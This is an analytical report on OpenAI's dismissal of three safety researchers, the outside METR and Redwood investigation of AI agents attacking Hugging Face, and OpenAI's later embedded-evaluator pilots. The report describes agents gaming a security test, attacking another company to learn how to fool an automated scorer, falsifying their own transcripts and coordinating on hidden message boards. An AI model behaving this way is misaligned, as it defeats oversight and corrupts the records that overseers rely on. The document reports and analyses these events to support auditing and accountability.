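Another reason the setting could have mattered to OpenAI is that a company that lets outsiders see confidential records will want to be able to check later what its staff told them, and it can't if an employee lets those messages delete themselves. This would be a breach of trust even if every message was harmless, and it fits OpenAI's emphasis on trust better than a proven leak would.

According to EconoTimes' summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI did not consider Signal an approved app for this purpose, but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Hindustan Times carried the Journal's story under the headline *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), which mentions only the chats as a reason. OpenAI had not mentioned Signal in its public statement of 9 October.

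The researchers didn't mention the Signal chats or the requests to unlock their phones in their letter either, although they knew in September that security staff were interested in the chats, if the Journal's account is right. This doesn't contradict Korbak's claim that OpenAI gave him no reason for his dismissal other than his communication with METR, because an investigator can ask about something that the employer never cites as grounds for dismissal. But the researchers presented the letter as a correction of the rumours, and they left out a fact that readers would have wanted to know. All three still deny that they broke any rules.

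### Were the rules clear?

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say they acted within "the working norms of the time" and that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Much of the dispute is over what was allowed, because both sides accept that the men talked extensively to outsiders and that Wang opened the email.

OpenAI and the researchers could both be partly right. OpenAI may have had clear general rules on confidential information and approved apps while the rules on what to tell METR and Redwood Research were still being worked out. An employee could then have acted in keeping with the purpose of the collaboration and still broken the general rules. Many workplaces also tolerate small breaches for years, such as everyone using an unapproved messaging app because it is convenient. When a company suddenly enforces such a rule, it can be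 true both that the rule was clear and that nobody followed it.

OpenAI's response gives the researchers some support here. The recommendations that the research leader endorsed include their request for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, which suggests that OpenAI didn't already have such rules. The company could reply that its rules on handling information were clear and only its rules on outside collaboration needed work, but for Korbak and Balesni the two are hard to separate.

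An earlier case counts somewhat against the researchers. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. Staff who did similar work two years later therefore had some warning that OpenAI might dismiss them for sharing a document they considered safe, although an informal understanding with senior managers could have given them good reason to think their case was different.

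OpenAI does not appear to have published the policies that were in force in August and September, or the dates on which it changed them. Publishing both would settle much of the dispute. Outsiders could at least see whether an ordinary employee would have understood the policies, and OpenAI would not have to reveal what the researchers had shared.

### What is still undisclosed

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit over the dismissals and no finding by a court or regulator appears to have become public. OpenAI seems to have added nothing of substance to its October statements about what the three researchers did. The table lists each allegation, its source and the researchers' reply. Several allegations are known only because the researchers repeated them to answer them.

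| Allegation | Source | Reply | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | OpenAI, on the record, in CBS News and ABC News | They acted in good faith and within the norms of the time | The information, the policies and the dates |
| They broke the rules repeatedly, and not only in work with an outside evaluation group | OpenAI, to NPR | No specific reply; Korbak says OpenAI gave him only one reason | How many violations there were, and who committed them |
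| They gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation | Unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal, in Sinkewicz | Balesni says he never shared company intellectual property | The organisation and the information |
| They passed model designs to Greenblatt, partly in disappearing Signal messages | The Wall Street Journal, in Free Press Journal and EconoTimes | They deny breaking any rules | The content and dates of the messages |
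| Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way | Korbak, who says OpenAI told him orally | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies | Which communication OpenAI objected to |
| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety groups | Balesni, who says OpenAI told him in his exit call | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The groups, the materials and what his superiors approved |
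| Wang accessed an executive's email | Wang, who says OpenAI gave her this reason | She had been given access, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes | The IT records and the executive's account |
| They leaked to The Information | Rumours that the three set out to answer in the letter | They were not the source and do not know who was | Whether OpenAI found the source |
| Someone shared a board-level memo | Rumours mentioned by Korbak and colleagues | OpenAI never raised it with them, and it rests on a mistaken assumption | The memo, and who is supposed to have shared it |

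## What have outside investigations found that the companies had not reported?

The dispute over the dismissals is partly about what OpenAI's staff told METR and Redwood Research. The two organisations published a detailed account of what they did with their access, so that is much easier to establish. Their investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the fullest evidence for the letter's claim that OpenAI needs outside scrutiny.

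A company may fail to report something because it doesn't know about it or because it has chosen to keep quiet. Outsiders can help in both cases. They need skill and good data to find what the company has missed, but to report what it already knows, they mostly need the freedom to publish.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July, eight days after the company admitted that its models were behind the intrusion. They planned two days on site, but according to METR, this grew to six because the investigators were still unsure their records were complete, and OpenAI twice invited them back.

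They worked from a copy of the agents' message board, which held about 1.2 million entries (mostly fragments of files), and from transcripts that each record one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

| Visit | Records available | What the draft report could support |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board only late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
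| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to decode what agents had posted | A much better understanding, but most of the agents' activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set | A nearly complete picture for the dates in scope |

On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then collected a much fuller set. When the investigators ran the check again, they could link 99 of 100 messages to agents in their transcripts.

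Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the other transcripts. It had chosen the first ones by searching for signs of an intrusion, a sensible way to start although it evidently missed most of what the agents did. But an evaluator who had accepted that selection and stopped after two days would have described the attack from a small part of the evidence.

### Why the agents attacked

METR and Redwood Research's most important correction was about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised OpenAI's explanation: it was to steal solutions to a security test. But the investigators found that the agents hardly needed solutions by then.

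In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

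OpenAI's technical report says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. METR's account partly overlaps with this, since it traces the first search for Hugging Face passwords to an agent seeking a restricted dataset from a similar test, but the interest in the scorer explains why hundreds of others joined in. The difference matters for safety because stealing answers is ordinary cheating, while attacking another company to learn how to hide cheating is an attempt to defeat oversight, even if the overseer is only software. The investigators found less evidence of agents trying to deceive people, and the clearest examples targeted Hugging Face and other outsiders, not OpenAI's staff.

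Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it had given the agents, so readers could suspect that vague instructions were to blame. METR reports that the instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw, and that agents discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it.

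### Scale and falsified records

According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, OpenAI said in July that two of its most capable models were responsible for the hack. The statement was accurate, since METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. But one model can run as thousands of agents at once, and some readers evidently took "two models" to mean a couple of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the investigators' figure of about 700 as a correction to the belief that only one or two agents were involved.

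OpenAI had already described the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, three weeks before the outside investigators published their report. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that their work had begun a week before the talk. Both teams were studying the same events at the time, so it is hard to say which team established what first.

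On their last visit, the investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of their own record so that it showed a command or result different from the real one. Earlier searches had missed this. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents also tried to rewrite older parts of their records, apparently without success. The true number of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about.

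This finding matters for audits in general because companies and outside evaluators both rely on logs to learn what an agent did, and an agent that can alter its log can mislead both. OpenAI confirmed to the investigators that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, but it could not rule out that the agents had.

The investigators looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. They also described how the agents organised themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to learn something useful to the group.

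### Why the authors called it brief

The investigators put the word "brief" in the title of their report, as NPR noted in October when describing calls for wider access. Six days is very little for more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model processes.)

The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule it out and doubted that they would have caught it. They did catch plain mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software without making clear that it was malicious. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis,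 and the investigators did not have time to read much of what some of the searches had found.

OpenAI had also set the boundaries. The investigators could look at 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions, six of which resembled METR's own proposal for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed scope excluded several other questions:

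- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate.

The investigators could not test the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. Their report is therefore a good account of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but it contains little about why OpenAI took so long to notice, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for that explanation.

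### What OpenAI disclosed by itself

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first wrote notes to one another on 12 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity. The staff who responded linked it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company closed the hole it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had attacked one other outside company's service.

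METR could not have reported most of this, because it was outside the agreed scope or happened before the dates the investigators' transcripts covered. Companies also sometimes find and publish bad news about themselves. OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own models before it called in METR. An internal alert on 19 July led it to the evidence, and it publicly took responsibility two days later. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to check its main findings. Anthropic, too, has reported incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder.

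OpenAI was candid, however, at a time when it had little to gain by leaving out facts that others might reveal. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was examining the evidence on its own servers, where it recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to TechSpot. It published its own technical account on 29 July, with specific lines of code that OpenAI's later report lacked. OpenAI also knew that METR and Redwood Research would publish on the same day as it did.

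### The German wiki

Another incident affected a less prominent party, a small German wiki run by volunteers. On 4 September, Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, described about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the wiki to share answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues thought these were probably not the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They also believed that OpenAI had noticed the posts and said nothing.

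OpenAI's agents had been using a message board of their own for roughly two months, and the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. It said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for what to report.

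That defence is partly persuasive, because a company that runs tens of thousands of agents cannot publish every failure, and readers would learn little if it did. But Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki but did not say when, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public.

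This is the clearest example from 2026 of outsiders reporting something a company apparently knew and had not disclosed. But it is weak evidence that auditors need to work inside OpenAI, because the researchers found the posts on the public internet. METR had spent six days on OpenAI's premises that summer and did not report the wiki.

The limits on METR's scope may explain this. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to create various kinds of unauthorised message boards since at least May, and an auditor who was free to choose what to examine would probably have asked for a list. Access to the building is worth much less if the company also decides which questions an auditor may pursue. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would keep its auditors but narrow their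 scope.

### Four companies at once

METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on which confidential details could be made public, and then wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

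The assessment covered the companies' own use of AI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this to change considerably within months.

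The Decoder says METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. No single company could have written such a report, because none can see its competitors' internal models and records. Similar incidents at several companies suggest a more general problem with the technology, whereas a reader of only one company's publications might blame an incident on bad luck or poor engineering.

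Events soon made the warning look reasonable. Agents at OpenAI began leaving one another notes the same month METR published the report. The July attack did not quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but the agents then did a great deal without the company's knowledge. The report did not prevent any of this. It was a general assessment of four companies, based on conditions in late winter, and nobody had asked METR to keep monitoring any particular system.

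The report has a serious weakness as evidence, which METR acknowledges. Any company could have left the project without explanation before approving the use of its information, so one that disliked METR's findings could have disappeared from the report without readers knowing why. All four stayed, which is mildly reassuring about these results but doesn't show what would happen if the findings were worse. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, so the public can judge METR's general conclusions but not all of the evidence behind them. METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

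### Testing shortly before release

Outside evaluations have more often been narrower. A company lets evaluators test a nearly finished model for a limited period before its release, and the public gets a summary at about the time the model comes out. In April 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3. A hurried tester may not find the right way to get a model to do a task, so a poor score does not necessarily mean that the model cannot do it. This kind of limited testing continued in July 2026, when Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6.

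This kind of testing is useful because it gives people some independent information about a model before they depend on it. But even with unlimited time, it would probably have missed what went wrong at OpenAI last summer. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that was not meant for release, so it was not due for a pre-release test. Much of the trouble also came from how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents, and an evaluator learns little about that by testing a model from outside.

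An outside evaluator can also review a company's written assessment of its own risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal report to review. Reviewers with such limited access can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot verify the facts.

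Evaluators with more access have reached more worrying conclusions. METR had extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That judgement is linked to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer also found several new weaknesses, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

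### Would OpenAI have found the same things?

Nobody can know what OpenAI would have missed without METR and Redwood Research, because its inquiry and theirs were never separate. Both ran during the same weeks and drew on the same records. OpenAI answered the investigators' questions, repeated their check on the missing transcripts and commented on their drafts, and it says their work informed its own analysis. A fair comparison would have required each team to write down its findings before talking to the other, which would have made both reports worse.

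OpenAI's staff had clear advantages over the investigators, since they could search the company's systems directly and knew how the models had been trained. They were also running their own search for serious deception in the transcripts, and told the investigators that they had not yet found anything notable. The investigators then found the falsified records. This may not show that outsiders are better at finding deception, because the two groups were probably looking for different things. The falsified records were small tests aimed at an automated scorer.

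The evidence is also selective. METR could investigate only the incidents that companies invited it to, and if a company handled an incident well by itself, there may never be an outside report for comparison. Outsiders also don't hear about incidents that a company has kept quiet, unless the agents leave traces in public, as they did with the wiki.

The check on the missing transcripts comes closest to finding something OpenAI would have overlooked. It showed that the records OpenAI had selected for the outside investigators covered less than a third of the relevant activity, and it led the company to collect more. But OpenAI's own investigators may already have had a fuller set than the one they handed over.

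## What did OpenAI promise, and what has it delivered?

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work on its premises, with access to unreleased models and training records that outside testers rarely see. This goes well beyond the terms it offered testers a year earlier but falls short of what Sam Altman promised on 12 September, as Transluce, one of the four, says in its announcement. By early December another, Apollo Research, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its access further.

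### The September pledge

Altman promised in a post on X that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The promise came after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people across the field and Anthropic had said it would set up a similar program. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, which also offered outsiders employee-level access.

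By the end of the month, outside groups were treating this as an industry commitment. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies had promised employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment, and their leaders had called for embedded evaluators as the first step in pacing the frontier. Apollo links that call to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

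"Employee-like" is a vague standard. No large company lets every employee see everything, and Jasmine Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over a single email. But an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking first, search shared documents, follow up something odd and come back to it next month, which an outside tester usually can't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the nonprofit research group GovAI published nine days after the pledge, interprets the phrase as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. Employees can't normally publish what they learn, so even complete employee access would do little for the public unless the evaluators also had a right to report what they found.

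*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains why Apollo wanted this kind of access. Companies had often given evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the July attack supports its argument, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

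### The 22 September principles and the White House Accord

Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted outside assessors to do. Its author, Lama Ahmad, leads the company's work with external safety experts. She wrote that assessors should be able to question OpenAI's assumptions, find risks it had overlooked and judge for themselves how well its safeguards work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

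Much of the document depends on safety claims, which OpenAI defines as specific assertions that bear on a model's safety and can be tested with evidence. The company should say which risks and conditions each claim covers and the assumptions behind it. A safety case combines such claims and must also state the remaining risk.

Ahmad named four areas for assessment. One is the safety cases, at every stage from training to public release. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. Another area is safeguards. Assessors would have "grey box" access, meaning they know more about a system than a customer would but less than its developers. They would try to defeat the protections with jailbreaks (prompts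 designed to make a model ignore its restrictions) and check whether the protections stop people from getting dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI also wanted authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions, an area close to what went wrong in July.

The document also contains seven principles for how the work should run. They give a company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it and let the company request redactions.

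Under this approach, an assessor gets the access needed to test a particular claim, whereas the pledge's employee-like access would also let them come across problems they weren't looking for. Claim-based access is easier to secure and should produce clearer answers, and Apollo itself recommends building embedded evaluations around developers' safety claims. But it can miss problems that nobody thought to write a claim about. The summer's investigators, who worked from an agreed list of questions, did not report the German wiki.

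When OpenAI later announced the November agreements, it presented them as fulfilling its commitment under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. He also suspects that OpenAI is retreating from a much stronger promise, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to the real thing.

The omission is only weak evidence of a retreat, because a company might prefer to cite a formal commitment over its chief executive's post on X. But it matters which promise people hold OpenAI to, because the letter's recommendation on auditors, which OpenAI endorsed, refers to the September commitments.

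### Apollo Research and the four claims

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. The resources it listed were model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with the staff responsible for the work.

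Apollo's project is the most ambitious of the four. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, which here means a model trying to undermine the mechanisms that its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
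2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, people would be able to detect that reasoning.

There is already some reason to doubt the first claim. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. The July incident raises doubts about the second claim, at least for the models involved, since some agents falsified their own records during a test to see if they could deceive an automated scorer. Whether that is subversion depends on whether the scorer counts as a control mechanism.

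The fourth claim became weaker during the autumn. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, the claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In November, both OpenAI and Apollo wrote "detectable". The change may be only stylistic, but the events of the summer show why it could matter. OpenAI's staff noticed an agents' message board in May, but the leaders who could have acted did not grasp its importance in time. To show that OpenAI would detect subversion, Apollo would need to examine whether a monitor could raise an alert, who reads the alerts, and what they do next.

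Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. It also promised computing power and access to researchers who could explain the context.

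### METR and the largest training run

OpenAI and METR plan to carry out two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. During such a run, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and can learn bad habits such as reward hacking, where it earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended.

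METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts and see what the misalignment monitors reported. OpenAI says that within this run METR will set its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. That is an improvement on the summer, when the investigators had seven fixed questions and had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. METR can also compare the monitors' records with the attempts themselves, which could reveal problems the monitors missed.

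In this assessment, METR can examine only one run, however large, so it will probably not find a similar problem in a smaller run or in the way staff use the finished model.

The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors. It would follow the summer's pilot, in which METR found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement for this one.

### Transluce and Goodfire

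Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December. That is a short time and includes the end-of-year holidays, but it is much longer than METR and Redwood Research had in the summer.

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses after a model's basic training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review mainly covers the tests rather than the models, but OpenAI relies on these tests when it says that a model behaves well, so a flaw in them could affect its judgement of every model it builds. The evaluators will see a selection of the tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also run some of their own tools on a handful of models, including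 at least one used only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw chains of thought.

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint, because Transluce agreed to the terms, knows them in full and has some interest in making its own project sound substantial. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

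Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, such as a finding that an unreleased model deceived its testers. Its access could still be useful, because the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them. But the restriction is stricter than the terms for METR and Redwood Research, which were able to publish a detailed account in August of what an internal research model had done.

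Goodfire's work looks less like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use their own software to help monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, and that Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this seems a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

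The work may still improve safety more than a critical report would, because a tool that catches a fault during training can prevent harm directly. But it gives the public little independent evidence about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

### The rules on talking and publishing

OpenAI has set common protocols for the pilots, covering scoping, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluators' announcements show how some of these work in practice.

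Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI provides the devices and workspace and pays for computing power, but Transluce accepts no other payment. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocol on conflicts also includes "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone can move between a company and the organisation checking it.

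OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. NPR reports that if anyone else contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. This process suits an evaluator who needs an engineer to explain a dataset, but it is much less useful to an employee worried about a manager's decision, because the company would know about the conversation before they could discuss anything of substance.

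The rule does have the merit of clarity. Korbak says OpenAI never told him what was wrong with his communications with METR. Under the new arrangement, the evaluator and the employee should at least know when they need permission.

An attestation rule also bars Apollo from publishing something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

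There are decent reasons for such a rule. One engineer may be mistaken about another team's work, and people speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words in a report. The rule matters most when there is no written record. If the employees who told Reuters about pressure to keep quiet over the German wiki had instead told an embedded evaluator, and nobody had put the pressure in writing, the evaluator could have published their account only with OpenAI's confirmation, which the company would probably have refused.

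Before Apollo or Transluce publishes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak without learning enough to judge whether Apollo is right. According to Apollo, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI also provides for a period of "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means giving a company time to fix a flaw before announcing it.

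If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. This gives the committee information that hasn't passed through OpenAI's management, which may be one of the more valuable parts of the agreement. Because the committee can delay a release, even an unpublished finding could change what OpenAI does.

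### How much has changed since 2025

OpenAI's terms for outside testers look restrictive beside Altman's pledge, but they compare well with earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms as of November 2025. By default, OpenAI gave testers models that it intended to release or considered ready for release, and it offered deeper access when an evaluation required it. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

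The sample contract that OpenAI published with that post classed the agreement's own terms as confidential. An evaluator bound by such a clause might have been unable to tell readers why its conclusions were so limited. A year later, Transluce has posted its terms online, and Apollo has the right to explain its conditions publicly. This change is a small burden on OpenAI when relations are good, but it becomes important as soon as an evaluator is unhappy.

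The restriction on internal-only models resembles one in the 2025 contract, which treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential unless OpenAI gave written permission to disclose them. OpenAI now lets outsiders study more of these models, but Transluce still can't publish what it finds in them.

The table compares the four agreements on the main things that an auditor with employee-like access would need.

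| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six people for four months | Two assessments, the second agreed only preliminarily | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | A continuing collaboration |
| Models and records | For the first stage, selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | The internal workings of models, including during training |
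| Freedom to choose questions | Four agreed claims | METR's own priorities within one run | OpenAI's own alignment tests; Transluce can request more access | Mainly problems that OpenAI's researchers need to solve |
| Talking to staff | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Not in OpenAI's list of access for the first assessment | Not in Transluce's list of access | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
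| Publishing | Two reports, subject to redaction and attestation | Under OpenAI's general protocol on publication | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |

GovAI recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months would roughly match that pace, but only while the pilot lasts. GovAI also recommended that assessments cover three areas from the start: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and alignment. The November agreements deal mostly with alignment and monitoring. None has security controls as its stated main subject, although weak controls let the July agents reach the internet and one another. OpenAI had itself asked for tests of security controls in September.

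### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale and helped discover the posts on the German wiki, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access". By her reading, only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers this essential because employees can point out what an outsider is missing.

She also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI has access to its internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Much of what a company's staff know never reaches a formal document. An auditor who could search staff conversations for mentions of message boards, for example, might have found the summer's other cases within an hour.

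OpenAI has some reason to be careful about giving evaluators access to Slack. Staff also use it to discuss customers, unreleased products and one another, and the company had just dismissed three people over the handling of sensitive information. These concerns would justify keeping evaluators out of some channels, but they are a weaker reason to keep them out of channels where researchers discuss the training run or the monitors under assessment.

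Mowshowitz is pleased that the pilots are happening at all. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable subjects, and notes that no one was forcing it to do anything. But he says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He saw a good sign in OpenAI's later decision to release data on its models' perplexity, one of the measures its researchers had linked to declining monitorability.

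Former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had warned in October that OpenAI might keep its auditors but narrow their access. In November, OpenAI gave evaluators less access than Altman had pledged, but they can now see more, and say more about their conditions, than under the 2025 terms. The three had also feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it has continued to do so.

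OpenAI responds that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns to help the industry develop good practice. Ahmad wrote on X that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

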